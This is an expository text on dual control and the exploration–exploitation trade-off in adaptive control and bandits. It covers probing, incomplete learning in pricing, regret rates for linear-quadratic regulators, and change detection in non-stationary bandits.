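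The benefit of probing is also largest when the estimate is near zero. With an estimate of 0, the probe lowers the expected sum of squared deviations over the two steps by 12 per cent, from 21 to 18.5. With an estimate of 1, the best action improves on the cautious one by only 2 per cent.

The value of probing also depends on how far the state is from its target. If the state is at its target and the estimate is 0, the best action is a push of about 0.3, which saves only 1 per cent. An agent far from its target needs to know the gain right away, while one at its target needs it only to correct future noise. A longer horizon leaves more noise to correct, so it raises the value of information in both situations. This is also why Åström's simulated dual controller could benefit from probing while its estimate of the gain was shrinking towards zero, before the gain had changed sign.

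### When waiting is cheap

Unlike an integrator, many systems drift back to their target on their own, and others run away from it. Bernhardsson (1989), in *Dual control of a first‐order system with two possible gains*, computed the dual control law for

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + noise

where the agent knows a, and b can take only two values. When a is small, so that deviations die out quickly, the dual controller does not probe at all. As the system becomes more unstable, it probes in a larger range of situations.

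An agent that knows the gain loses only the noise variance s per step, while for a between 0 and 1 an idle agent's average loss settles at s/(1 − a²). If a is 0.5, the idle agent loses 1.33s per step, so knowing the gain could save at most a third of s. If a is 0.9, the idle agent loses 5.3s per step, and knowing the gain could save up to 4.3s, about thirteen times as much. At a = 1, the idle agent's expected loss rises by s at every step without limit.

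Waiting is therefore a reasonable response to a change in the gain if the system is strongly stable. The deviation will shrink while the agent does nothing, and a test would disturb the system as it returns to its target. Waiting gives the agent no information about the gain, but that information has little value here.

In an unstable system, a deviation grows while the agent waits. With a = 1.2, it grows about sixfold in ten steps. The agent will have to act eventually, and by then it will be much further from its target and know no more about the gain. It is therefore best to test the gain early, while the deviation is still small. In a stable system, the agent can wait because the deviation shrinks on its own.

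An agent can often tell which situation it is in without a test, by watching whether deviations still die out after a suspected change. Bernhardsson's agent already knows the parameter *a*, but an agent that must estimate *a* has to allow for the chance that the system has become unstable, in which case a long wait could be harmful.

All of these results are for agents that minimize expected cost. An agent that guards against the worst case can reach a different conclusion. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a system that starts at zero, where an unknown parameter multiplies the state and an adversary chooses both this parameter and the disturbances. The agent tries to keep the largest deviation as small as possible. An initial probe moves the state before the agent has any information, and the adversary can then choose the parameter that amplifies this displacement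 the most. If the uncertainty about the parameter is Δ and the probe has size h, the agent does worse than the optimum by at least hΔ. With Δ equal to 2, a probe of 0.5 raises the worst deviation from 3 to at least 4. The optimal controller stays passive until a disturbance moves the state away from zero.

This agent can remain passive because any disturbance that moves the state also starts to reveal the unknown parameter. An agent can learn an unknown gain only by acting, however, and Rantzer's worst-case controller, described in the first section, does probe for it. Whether an agent probes here depends as much on what it can learn without probing as on how risk-averse it is.

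### Adding a bonus or planning ahead

*Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation Unstructured Environments* (Johnson, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides practical approximations to dual control into two kinds. Explicit methods make the controller probe by adding, for example, a test signal or a bonus in the cost function for reducing uncertainty. Implicit methods approximate the dynamic program itself, so the controller probes only when it predicts that the information will lower the cost.

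A simple explicit method chooses the action that minimises

expected cost of the next step + w × remaining variance

for some fixed weight w. This is easy to compute, and it can prevent turn-off, because an action of zero no longer looks attractive when the variance is large. The weight is the difficulty. In the example from Wang, Colin and colleagues, w = 1 gives exactly the right action with one decision left after the present one. On the last step it gives the wrong action. With an estimate of 0 and a variance of 4, the agent still plays 0.87 and pays 0.75 for information it will never use. And if a hundred later decisions depend on one measurement, the right weight is 100, so an agent with a weight of 1 would probe far too little.

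The main objection to a fixed bonus is that the agent keeps giving up performance to reduce uncertainty that has no effect on its task. If the parameter is constant, this may not last long, since the variance falls as the agent learns. If the parameter drifts, the uncertainty keeps returning, and the agent keeps giving up performance to reduce it. A test signal of fixed size has the same problem, because it reduces performance as much after the agent has learned the gain as before. In a system with many unknowns, the agent may also spend its effort on whichever ones are easiest to learn about, whether or not its task depends on them. Heirung and colleagues, who had used such bonuses in their own earlier controllers, call the approach heuristic and suboptimal.

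Some designers answer the objection by deriving the information term from the task. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) considers a controller that tracks an unknown best operating point. The expected squared distance to that point equals the squared distance to its estimated position plus the variance of the estimate. The variance term rewards exploration, and the designer doesn't have to choose an arbitrary weight for it. However, the weight still doesn't grow with the number of later decisions that the information will improve.

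*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) keeps an explicit information term in a controller for a car that is unsure how a human driver will behave. The paper proves a limit on how much other performance the controller can give up for information, and this limit falls as the remaining ambiguity falls. This answers the objection that an explicit method must keep giving up the same amount of performance forever. The proof doesn't show that each probe is worth the performance it gives up, and the paper notes that keeping this loss small doesn't by itself ensure good performance.

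Implicit methods don't use the bonus. Heirung and colleagues work with systems whose output depends only on past actions, not on past outputs. In these systems, the planned actions determine all future variances in advance, so the controller can include those variances directly in its forecast of the loss, using predicted values in place of future measurements. In their simulation, with two unknown parameters and a very vague initial belief, the first action was small, the next ones were more exploratory, and the output reached its target after four steps. Probing faded as the uncertainty shrank. Each decision took about 0.4 seconds on a laptop.

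*An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) tests another implicit method on a system with an unknown gain. The true gain was 3, but the controller's prior had a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, which left the sign uncertain. The controller used its first action to gain information, and its plans at that stage included moves away from the target. It then explored less and brought the state to the target.

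Johnson and colleagues apply the idea to an off-road vehicle that can't see behind obstacles. Their controller generates hundreds of candidate routes and predicts which ground would come into view on each one. It lowers its uncertainty about that ground, then averages the route's penalty over 1,000 random versions of the terrain. The penalty covers factors such as time, stability and collisions, with no reward for seeing more. Revealing hidden ground lowers a route's penalty only if the view makes the drive safer or faster, so the vehicle can leave most of the map unexplored.

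They compared it in simulation with a controller that treats unseen ground as clear. On an off-road course with 400 candidate routes per decision, their controller succeeded in 84 of 100 runs and the other in 8. The other controller's failures were all collisions with hidden obstacles, while theirs failed only by not stopping properly at the goal. A controller with a perfect map succeeded in 94 runs and was about a second faster over a drive of 12 to 13 seconds. With 4,000 candidate routes, the controller that treats unseen ground as clear crashed in every run, because it found more aggressive routes through ground it wrongly treated as empty.

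This is good evidence against ignoring uncertainty, but weaker evidence about the choice between explicit and implicit methods, since neither of the other two controllers had an information bonus. Some of the improvement came from plain caution. In one run the vehicle took a wide turn and never entered the unseen area. Johnson and colleagues note that, unlike vehicles with an explicit reward for seeing, it often didn't swing wide at corners to get a better view.

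The implicit method also needed tuning. The designers had to set how quickly predicted views would reduce uncertainty. If they set this rate too low, the vehicle wouldn't explore, and if too high, it drove less safely. Where an explicit method needs a good weight for information, an implicit one needs a good forecast of how much the agent will learn.

No method has yet proved best in general. Wang, Colin and colleagues extended their two-step solution to ten steps by reapplying it at each step, and compared it with five common strategies, including certainty equivalence, added random noise that fades over time, and Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the current belief. Their method did well, mainly because it adjusted the amount of probing to the current estimate and its variance. But they stress that over long horizons no approximation is guaranteed to beat the others consistently.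 Bar-Shalom and Tse drew much the same conclusion from two periods.

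## When ordinary operation teaches enough, and when it does not

An agent doesn't need to probe if the actions it would take anyway already tell it what it needs to know. Whether they do depends on which part of the dynamics is uncertain. Take the system

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t+1)

and suppose the agent always responds to a deviation in proportion to its size, with u = −k y. The dynamics then become

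y(t+1) = (a − b k) y(t) + e(t+1)

so the data reveal the multiplier a − bk and nothing else about a or b. With k = 1, a system with a = 1 and b = 0.5 halves each deviation, and so does a system with a = 1.5 and b = 1. The agent could watch forever without telling them apart. But they call for different actions, because cancelling the whole deviation takes u = −2y in the first system and u = −1.5y in the second. Engineers call this the problem of closed-loop identifiability, since the feedback from state to action closes a loop.

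If the agent knows that b is 0.5, the same data are enough. It observes a multiplier of 0.5, adds back bk = 0.5 and concludes that a is 1. Noise keeps moving the state, so the estimate becomes more precise without deliberate exploration. If the agent knows a instead, it can work out b in the same way, as long as k isn't close to zero. When both are uncertain, the agent can't separate them from these data, because the feedback makes the action a fixed multiple of the state. It needs excitation, which means enough variation in its actions and states to identify the parameters.

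After a change, the agent therefore has to work out which parameter changed. Suppose it has been running with k = 1 on the system with a = 1 and b = 0.5, and the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Either a has risen to 1.3 or b has fallen to 0.2. The agent will raise k to 2.6 if it blames a, and to 5 if it blames b. If b fell and the agent wrongly blames a, the new multiplier is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, so deviations still die out. If a rose and the agent wrongly blames b, the multiplier is 1.3 − 2.5 = −1.2, so each deviation is larger than the last and has the opposite sign.

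That mistake does show whether a rose or b fell. Apart from noise, the two values of k give two equations, a − b = 0.8 and a − 5b = −1.2, and only a = 1.3 and b = 0.5 satisfy both. A smaller change in k would also distinguish the two explanations, with less risk but more slowly. Raising k from 1 to 1.2 gives a multiplier of 0.70 if a rose and 0.76 if b fell, and the agent would need roughly 500 steps to tell these apart with any confidence.

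### Learning that stops at a wrong answer

A wrong belief can last forever if the actions it recommends produce the results it predicts. This is called incomplete learning.

It can't happen in the system above if the agent is certainty-equivalent and its only loss is y². That agent chooses k to make its estimated multiplier zero. If the true multiplier is also zero, k is the best choice whatever a and b are. If the true multiplier is not zero, the data contradict the agent's belief. The agent therefore learns how to act, though it may never learn a and b separately.

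This changes once the loss penalizes actions. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives an example, simplified here by leaving out one of its two states. The loss per step is 0.82y² + u², the noise has variance 1, and the agent believes a = 0.6 and b = 1. The best rule under that belief is u = −0.3y, so the agent expects a multiplier of 0.3. All the systems in this table produce that multiplier.

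| True a | True b | Best k | Average loss with k = 0.3 | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the action has no effect. The deviations die out by themselves, but the agent attributes this to its corrections and never sees data that would show otherwise. It keeps taking useless actions, and each one adds a loss, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

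Vivek Borkar and Pravin Varaiya found an early counterexample of this kind in 1979, for systems that jump at random between a finite number of states. Their agent had a finite list of candidate models. It picked the model that best fitted the data and followed the best control rule for that model. Its estimate could settle on a wrong model that predicted the same jump probabilities as the true one under the rule in use. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) cites similar results from the 1980s by Kumar and Polderman, in which greedy control narrows the parameters only to a set that may be large.

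Sellers who are learning about demand face the same problem, which is easiest to see when only two demand models are possible. J. Michael Harrison, Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi studied that case in 2012. Suppose a shop sells either 20 − 2p units a day at price p (model A) or 14 − p units (model B), plus noise. The best price is 5 under model A, for a revenue of 50, and 7 under model B, for a revenue of 49. At a price of 6, both models predict sales of 8 units.

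Suppose the shop gives model A a probability of one third. Expected sales are then 16 − (4/3)p, and the price that maximises expected revenue is 6. The shop charges 6, sells about 8 units and learns nothing, because both models predict sales of 8 at that price. Its belief stays at one third, so it charges 6 again the next day. Compared with charging the best price, it forgoes expected revenue of 2 a day if model A is true and 1 a day if model B is true.

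*Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) calls such a price uninformative and such a belief confounding. The shop can get stuck without starting at the confounding belief. As its belief approaches one third, its price approaches 6 and each day's sales become less informative, much as a cautious controller's actions shrink when its estimated gain nears zero. Even counting the value of information may not prevent this. The truckload paper studies a pricing rule that includes the value of information from the next observation, and finds that for some pairs of demand models the rule still selects the uninformative price. Moving the shop's price by a small amount h costs (4/3)h² in expected revenue, but it separates the two predictions by only h units, so the evidence it yields is also proportional to h². If a small test costs more revenue than its information is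 worth, making the test smaller doesn't help.

A deliberate test would still pay off here if the shop stays open long enough. Charging 5 instead of 6 lowers expected revenue by 4/3 a day and makes the models' predictions differ by one unit. If daily sales vary by about one unit, ten days at the lower price would usually identify the right model. Knowing the model is then worth an average of 4/3 a day, so the shop recovers the cost of the test in about ten more days.

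The trap isn't limited to two models. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) considers an electricity company that pays customers to cut their consumption. If the company prices by certainty equivalence, its prices may vary too little to correct its estimate of demand. In simulations of a similar company in *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017), the price quickly settled well away from the best one, and regret grew linearly. When the company added random variation to its prices, the estimates converged on the true values.

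Acting on the current estimate doesn't always cause this problem. Some businesses have to vary their actions anyway. Arnoud den Boer and Bert Zwart showed in 2015 that a seller with a limited stock in each selling season can learn with only a slight change to the certainty-equivalent rule, because the best price changes as stock sells. Hssaine, Hu and Pike-Burke (2025), in *On the Limited Cost of Consistency in Points-Based Rewards Programs*, found a case that needs no deliberate exploration. A café offers a free coffee after N purchases and has to learn which N is best. Customers buy more often as they get closer to the reward. Even if the café never changes N, its customers keep moving from zero points to N and back, so it sees how they behave at every distance from the reward. Hssaine and colleagues prove that choosing the N that currently looks best gives regret of the lowest possible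 order.

### A zero bid that ends learning

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a trap that is easier to fall into, because the uninformative action is doing nothing. An online florist sells 15 bouquets over a season of 20 periods and can bid for advertising clicks from a search engine. Some customers find the shop without advertising, so sales continue at a bid of zero, but those sales don't show how many extra customers a bid would bring.

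In one set of simulations, clicks were cheap and demand was strong, but the florist was initially 98 per cent sure that no affordable bid would bring in customers. The certainty-equivalent florist averaged over its beliefs, concluded that bidding didn't pay and never bid in any of 200 runs of 1,000 seasons. It missed out on $465 of a possible $826 a season.

Mohammadi compared certainty equivalence with Thompson sampling, which acts on random draws from the belief. With one draw per season, the florist has a 2 per cent chance of drawing a market where bids work, so it should take about 50 seasons to make its first bid. In the simulations it took 51. With a new draw in each of the 20 periods, it took about three seasons. The total loss over 1,000 seasons was about $465,000 for certainty equivalence, $23,000 with one draw per season and $2,000 with one draw per period.

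Certainty equivalence did better when its plan included bidding. With an evenly spread initial belief and a strong market, it lost $11 over 500 seasons, against $25 for the florist that drew every period. Its ordinary bids kept producing the data it needed, so it had nothing to gain from exploring. But averaged over all the markets in the simulation, it lost $74, against $34 for the florist that drew every period. The exact figures depend on an invented florist, but the mechanism requires only that a zero bid gives no data about paid clicks.

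### Why regret grows like the square root of time

The examples so far show that learning can stop. A large body of theory covers how much an agent must lose to ensure that it keeps learning. The standard setting is the linear-quadratic regulator, in which the dynamics are linear and the loss is quadratic in both the state and the action. The two main growth rates found for the agent's regret over T steps are √T and log T. Over 10,000 steps, √T is 100 and log T is about 9. Over a million steps, they are 1,000 and about 14.

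Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse an agent that acts on its current estimate and adds a small random amount to each action. Their main result is that once the estimation error is small, the extra loss per step is proportional to its square. The loss is nearly flat around the best feedback, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small departure from it adds very little loss.

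The √T rate follows from this. Let v be the variance of the random addition, and leave out constant factors. The additions themselves cost v per step, or Tv in total. After T steps they have produced evidence in proportion to Tv, so the squared estimation error is about 1/(Tv). That error costs 1/(Tv) per step, or 1/v over the whole run. Regret is therefore about

T v + 1/v

This is smallest when v = 1/√T, where both terms equal √T. For a run of 10,000 steps, the best variance is 0.01, so the additions have a typical size of 0.1. An agent that doesn't know T in advance can make the variance at time t proportional to 1/√t.

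This calculation depends heavily on the error being squared. Sarah Dean and colleagues had earlier analysed a robust controller, but they could bound its extra loss only in proportion to the error itself. With that bound, the second term becomes √(T/v), the best variance is larger, and the total grows like T^(2/3), which is about 464 over 10,000 steps. But Mania and colleagues stress that the certainty-equivalent controller needs a much more accurate estimate than the robust one before anyone can guarantee that it keeps the system stable. The robust controller is therefore more useful soon after a change, when the estimate is poor, and the certainty-equivalent controller does better later.

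Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that no method can beat √T in general. Their argument uses the identification problem from the start of this section. If k is the best feedback for a system (a, b), then for any δ, the system (a + δk, b + δ) has the same multiplier under that feedback. An agent that always plays u = −ky can't tell the two systems apart, but for most systems, the best feedback for the second differs from k by an amount proportional to δ.

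The agent can only learn δ by departing from u = −ky. Let D be the sum of its squared departures over the run. If the first system is the true one, these departures add about D to the loss. They also leave a squared error of about 1/D in the estimate of δ, which adds about T/D to the loss if the second system is true. The agent can't make both D and T/D smaller than √T. Simple random noise does as well as any other choice of departures, up to a constant factor, because the evidence and the loss both depend on D.

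Simchowitz and Foster also show that regret grows like m√(nT) for a system with n state variables and m action variables, and that random noise achieves this rate too. Doubling the number of action variables therefore doubles the regret, and doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 40 per cent.

### When the agent can learn without paying for it

Regret grows much more slowly if ordinary operation reveals everything that matters. The squared error after t steps is then about 1/t, even without tests. The loss at each step is also about 1/t, so the total regret over T steps is about log T.

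Cassel and colleagues prove that this happens, up to an extra factor of log T, in two situations. In the first, the agent knows how its actions affect the state but not how the state evolves by itself. The noise in the system then provides all the exploration the agent needs. Their algorithm warms up with a feedback rule already known to be stable. It then runs in phases, each four times as long as the last, and acts on its latest estimate in each. If the state or the feedback ever grows past a set limit, the algorithm returns to the original rule permanently.

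In the second situation, the agent knows how the state evolves but not how its actions affect it, and the best policy must also use every action variable to a meaningful degree. *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Jedra, 2021) removes the extra factor of log T in both situations, with a method that can update its estimate at every step.

Cassel and colleagues show that regret of √T is unavoidable without the condition on the best policy, even when the state and the action are each a single number. For example, suppose deviations die out by themselves, the agent knows a, and the gain is either β or −β for some small β. The best action is then close to zero. If the agent does nothing, it loses about β² per step, or Tβ² in total. To find the sign, it needs actions whose squares add up to about 1/β², and it loses about that much by taking them. With β = 0.1 and 10,000 steps,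 the agent loses about 100, or √T, either way. With a larger gain, it could find the sign with less exploration, and with a smaller one, the sign would matter less, so the loss is greatest in between.

Outside information can replace this knowledge. *Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems* (Akbari, Gharesifard and Linder, 2022) shows that regret can grow like a power of log T even when the agent knows neither part of the dynamics, if it periodically receives a hint.

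The same distinction appears in pricing. The proof of the √T limit in *Structured Dynamic Pricing* (2023) compares two demand models that differ by an amount proportional to T^(−1/4). Ignoring a difference of that size costs about 1/√T per sale, or √T in all, and detecting it requires moving away from the uninformative price. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (Wang, Talluri and Li, 2021) lists, among earlier results, a method by Qiang and Bayati with regret of order log T for a seller that already has an established price. If the seller knows how much it sells at that price, only the slope of demand remains unknown, and sales at any other price help reveal it.

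### Optimal policies that teach nothing

Ingvar Ziemann and Henrik Sandberg studied which systems need deliberate tests using Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data can be used to distinguish nearby parameter values. For an unknown gain, this is the precision that the agent's actions add to its belief. When a and b are both unknown, an agent playing u = −ky gathers no information about shifts that change a by δk and b by δ.

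Ziemann and Sandberg call an optimal policy uninformative if it gathers no information about some parameter change that would alter the best controller. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) extends their argument to agents that see the state only through noisy measurements. When the optimal policy is uninformative, a policy with low regret must stay close to it and so gathers very little information about such changes. Without that information, its regret grows at least as fast as √T.

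Earlier work left open whether regret of order log T is always possible when the optimal policy is informative. Liu's *Controller Identifiability* shows that it is, at least for systems within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of one the agent already knows. Regret grows no faster than log T if every parameter change that the agent can't detect while using the best feedback also leaves the best feedback the same. Otherwise, it grows like √T. If small parameter changes have no first-order effect on the best feedback, the agent can keep using its old rule and its regret stays bounded.

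The second state in Liu's example shows how an invisible change can be harmless. Call that state z and suppose it follows

z(t+1) = q (0.3 y(t) + u(t)) + noise

with q unknown. Under the rule u = −0.3y, the bracket is zero, so the agent learns nothing about q. But the action that makes the bracket zero is also the best action for both states, whatever q is. An agent that ran tests to find q would be paying for information it could never use. In the table above, by contrast, the invisible changes in a and b did alter the best action.

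Some changes are harmful and no test can reveal them. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, describes a system with two states, z and h. The agent measures z with some noise but never measures h, although h counts towards its loss. The hidden state follows

h(t+1) = θ z(t) + u(t) + noise

and z is pure noise that the action doesn't affect. The best action is −θ/4 times the latest measurement of z, so the agent needs to know θ. But θ affects only h, which the agent never sees. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T whatever the agent does. The agent needs another sensor here, and a bolder test would only add to its losses.

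In that paper Liu also classifies how regret grows for every system of this general type, including some that have rates in between, such as T^(1/3). If the loss depends only on what the agent measures and on its own actions, the worst possible rate is √T. When the possible systems and their losses are specified exactly, a finite calculation can determine the rate, so a designer could in principle find out whether ordinary operation will be enough before the agent has collected any data.

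### How far the rates apply

One reading of these results is that elaborate probing isn't worth the effort. In a linear system with a quadratic loss, an agent can get the best possible rate by acting on its estimate and adding a little random noise, and in some systems it doesn't need the noise. No method can achieve a better rate, including the exact dual controller, which is very hard to compute.

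But a rate describes growth over long runs and leaves out constant factors. Halving a method's regret at every horizon doesn't change its rate, but it could decide whether a factory uses the method. The guarantees also apply only once T is large enough, and the constants in them can be enormous. One factor in Simchowitz and Foster's bound is a measure of how hard the system is to control, raised to a power above five. Over short runs, the choice of method can matter a great deal. In Tse's 20-step simulations, dual control did far better than certainty equivalence without added noise.

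The theorems also assume that the system never changes. The random additions can shrink over time only because old evidence stays valid. After 10,000 steps their typical size has fallen to 0.1, so if the gain changes then, the agent is testing very little when it needs new evidence. Methods that allow for changes have to keep testing or restart their tests, and different regret bounds apply to them.

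Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, shows that drift during a quiet period can lead to sudden errors later, which engineers call bursts. Suppose an agent holds a state at its target and barely needs to act, while the gain falls by 0.001 per step. After 2,000 steps the gain has gone from 1 to −1, with almost no sign of the change in the data. The next large correction then goes in the wrong direction. Tsakalis proves that a broad class of estimators is vulnerable to bursts. Slower drift doesn't remove the danger, because the size of the worst burst depends mainly on how far the parameters can move in total.

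Small disturbances can have a similar effect even if the parameters are constant. If the true gain is 1 and the agent's actions have size 0.01, a disturbance of only 0.02 that always opposes the action makes the gain look like −1. With actions of size 1, the disturbance would have to be a hundred times larger. The regret theorems exclude this case by assuming that the noise is independent of the agent's actions.

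Finally, the theorems treat every error as recoverable. Mania and colleagues require an accurate initial estimate, while Cassel and colleagues, like Simchowitz and Foster, give the agent a stable feedback rule at the start. An agent whose system has just changed may have neither, since its old rule may now be driving the state away. Liu's classification partly removes this requirement, because its policy can search for a stabilising rule during operation while adding expected losses that grow no faster than log T. But the state may become very large during the search, and the analysis counts this only as a large quadratic loss. A wood-chip refiner can't run such a search, because its plates may collide before the controller finds the right rule.

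## Noticing a change and deciding when to test again

An agent with long experience is poorly prepared for a change in its system, because its stated uncertainty is small and no longer correct. For example, suppose the integrator agent from the first section estimates the gain as 1, with a variance of 0.01, when the true gain flips to −1. With the state at 5, its cautious action is −4.95, close to the certainty-equivalent action of −5, so caution gives almost no protection. The state moves to about 10 instead of the expected value near 0.

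Under the agent's belief, that prediction error is almost nine standard deviations. But the updating formula assumes a constant gain, so it lowers the estimate only to 0.61, which still has the wrong sign. It also cuts the variance from 0.01 to 0.008, making the agent more confident in that estimate.

### Forgetting

One remedy is to give old data less weight. Garivier and Moulines (2008) analyse two ways of doing this in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. The first multiplies the weight of every past observation by a discount factor at each step. With a factor of 0.99, an observation has about 37 per cent of its original weight after 100 steps. The second uses only observations from a sliding window of recent steps.

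Forgetting keeps the agent uncertain even when nothing changes. In the integrator with actions of size one, a forgetting factor of 0.99 keeps the variance at or above 0.01, however long the gain stays constant. The right amount of forgetting depends on how often the system changes, which the agent rarely knows. For payoffs between 0 and 1 over 10,000 steps, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives a window of about 430 steps if there are two changes and 61 if there are a hundred.

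Discounting is also risky for an idle agent, because nothing replaces the information it discards. Over 500 steps without action, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the variance of the agent's estimate from 0.01 to about 1.5. If the next action has size one, it then adds 60 per cent of that step's noise to the estimate.

The agent can also widen its belief by adding a fixed amount to the variance at each step, as mentioned in the first section, but it has to guess that amount. If it adds 0.001, it needs about 22 actions of size one to bring its estimate from 1 down to 0 after the gain flips to −1. If it adds 0.1, it needs only two or three, but noise keeps its estimate off by about 0.4 even while the gain is constant.

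Günter Beck and Volker Wieland brought this problem to economic policy in *Learning and Control in a Changing Economic Environment* (2002), where the policymaker's unknown parameter varies over time. In *The Dual Approch in an Infinite Horizon Model with a Time-Varying Parameter*, Amman and Tucci (2022) let the gain drift but keep returning to a long-run average. Suppose the gain keeps 90 per cent of its distance from that average at each step and random shocks add 0.02 to the variance. If the agent does nothing, the variance of its estimate levels off at about 0.105, so it never loses all knowledge of the gain. Amman and Tucci derive the caution and probing terms for this case and for one where the policymaker has to act on last period's estimate, which they consider common in fiscal policy.

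An agent can also restart its learning on a schedule. It then relearns things that haven't changed, and a change just after one restart can mislead it until the next. *Change Point Detection Approach for Online Control* (Muthirayan, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in methods that explore first and then exploit. If the system changes just as exploration ends, the agent uses the wrong estimate from then on.

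Discounting and widening change what the agent believes, but they don't necessarily make it collect new data, because a certainty-equivalent agent ignores the added uncertainty.

### The abandoned option

Suppose an agent has two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 or nothing. Option A gives the reward 60 per cent of the time and B only 40 per cent, so the agent uses A. Then B's rate rises to 90 per cent. A's rewards don't change, so the agent keeps getting 0.3 less per step, on average, than it would from B, with no sign that anything is wrong.

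If the agent knows that B is worth either 0.4 or 0.9, about ten tries of B are enough to make it confident. Suppose it checks B once every n steps. The rise then goes unseen for about 10n steps, which costs 3n. Each check before the rise costs 0.2, so over T steps the checks cost up to 0.2T/n. For a run of 10,000 steps with one rise, this gives:

| Steps between checks | Cost of checks | Cost of delay | Total |
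|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 15 | 415 |
| 26 | 77 | 78 | 155 |
| 200 | 10 | 600 | 610 |

The best total grows like √T, and with Γ separate rises it grows like √(ΓT).

Garivier and Moulines prove that no schedule of checks can beat the √T rate. Suppose the agent would make N checks of B in T steps if nothing changed, or about one on average in each period of T/N steps. Now suppose B rises from 0.4 to 0.9 for one of these N periods, chosen at random. One check can't reliably distinguish the two values, so the agent carries on much as before and loses 0.3 per step for most of the period, a total proportional to T/N. If B never rises, the agent loses 0.2N on its checks. The product of these two losses is proportional to T for any N, so at least one is of order √T or more.

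This is a problem for the best algorithms for fixed bandits. One standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest total. UCB tries an inferior option only about log T times, which is very efficient if nothing changes. But if the inferior option improves, the argument above implies that UCB's regret can be of order T/log T, almost as bad as if it never noticed the change.

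In the linear systems of the previous section, the √T limit came from differences between systems that shrink as T grows. Here B's advantage stays at 0.3, and the limit arises because the agent doesn't know when to test B.

A fall in the value of the option the agent is using is easier to notice, because every step provides data about it. But old data can still delay the response. Garivier and Moulines simulated three options worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, with the third rising to 0.9 at step 3,000 and falling back to 0.4 at step 5,000. UCB responded to the rise quickly, because it had tried the third option so few times that its bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first option. An agent that has seen 2,000 payoffs averaging 0.9 needs another 8,000 averaging 0.4 before the overall average falls to 0.5. Discounting and the sliding window both responded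 much faster.

### Detecting a change

A change detector lets the agent keep its old data until there is evidence that the data is out of date. One common detector, the generalised likelihood ratio test, splits an option's record at every possible point and measures how much better the data fits two averages, one for each side of the split, than a single average. If the improvement at the best split exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the agent restarts its learning.

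The threshold determines the balance between false alarms and delay. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of log(n^1.5 × √T) after n observations in a run of T steps, based on a target false-alarm probability of 1/√T. In the example above, if the run lasts 10,000 steps, the target is 1 per cent. If the agent has checked B 100 times before the rise and the payoffs match their expected frequencies, the detector needs about 27 checks after the rise. The earlier figure was ten because it assumed that the agent knew B's possible values. With a target of 10 per cent, the detector still needs about 21 checks.

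The detector also needs enough data from before the change. If the agent had checked B only 20 times before the rise, it would need about 180 checks afterwards.

A false alarm makes the agent discard good data and collect it again. The risk is particularly high when an option's rewards vary in spells. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) studies options that move between states whether or not the agent uses them. Suppose an option's average reward is 0.9 in good spells and 0.3 in bad ones, with each spell lasting about 50 steps. A detector could raise an alarm at every new spell, although the option's long-run average stays at 0.6. To avoid this, the agent has to watch for longer than a typical spell, which delays the detection of real changes. In the paper's regret bound, the extra regret from testing and detection doubles if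 the states take four times as long to mix.

At the other extreme, a detector can be so strict that it never raises an alarm. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that MASTER, an earlier general method, tests for violations of the learner's theoretical regret guarantee, and that this test can't trigger in runs shorter than about 143 billion steps.

### What forced tests cost

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, combine a standard learner with a change detector and force the agent to try every option from time to time. They bound the regret by adding the losses from five sources: false alarms, late detections, relearning after restarts, the normal delay before each alarm, and the forced tests. The rate of forced tests rises with the number of alarms, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance how many changes to expect.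 With N changes and K options over T steps, regret grows no faster than √(KNT log T), and they prove that no method can beat √(KNT). The upper bound requires changes to be at least about √(T log T) steps apart, or roughly 1,100 steps in a run of 100,000.

In simulations with five options and 100,000 steps, forced tests initially took up only about 0.12 per cent of the agent's time, or about one test of each option every 4,200 steps. With about ten changes per run, the best combination of learner and detector detected about 80 per cent of the changes and had a regret of 972, against 8,541 for the same learner without a detector. With over 3,000 changes per run, on average only 32 steps apart, the combinations detected between 2 and 6 per cent of them, but most still had lower regret than learners without a detector.

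Among the learners without a detector, plain UCB had lower regret than a more efficient variant at every frequency of change. Huang and colleagues attribute this to UCB trying inferior options more often, which is wasteful in a fixed environment but helps after a change.

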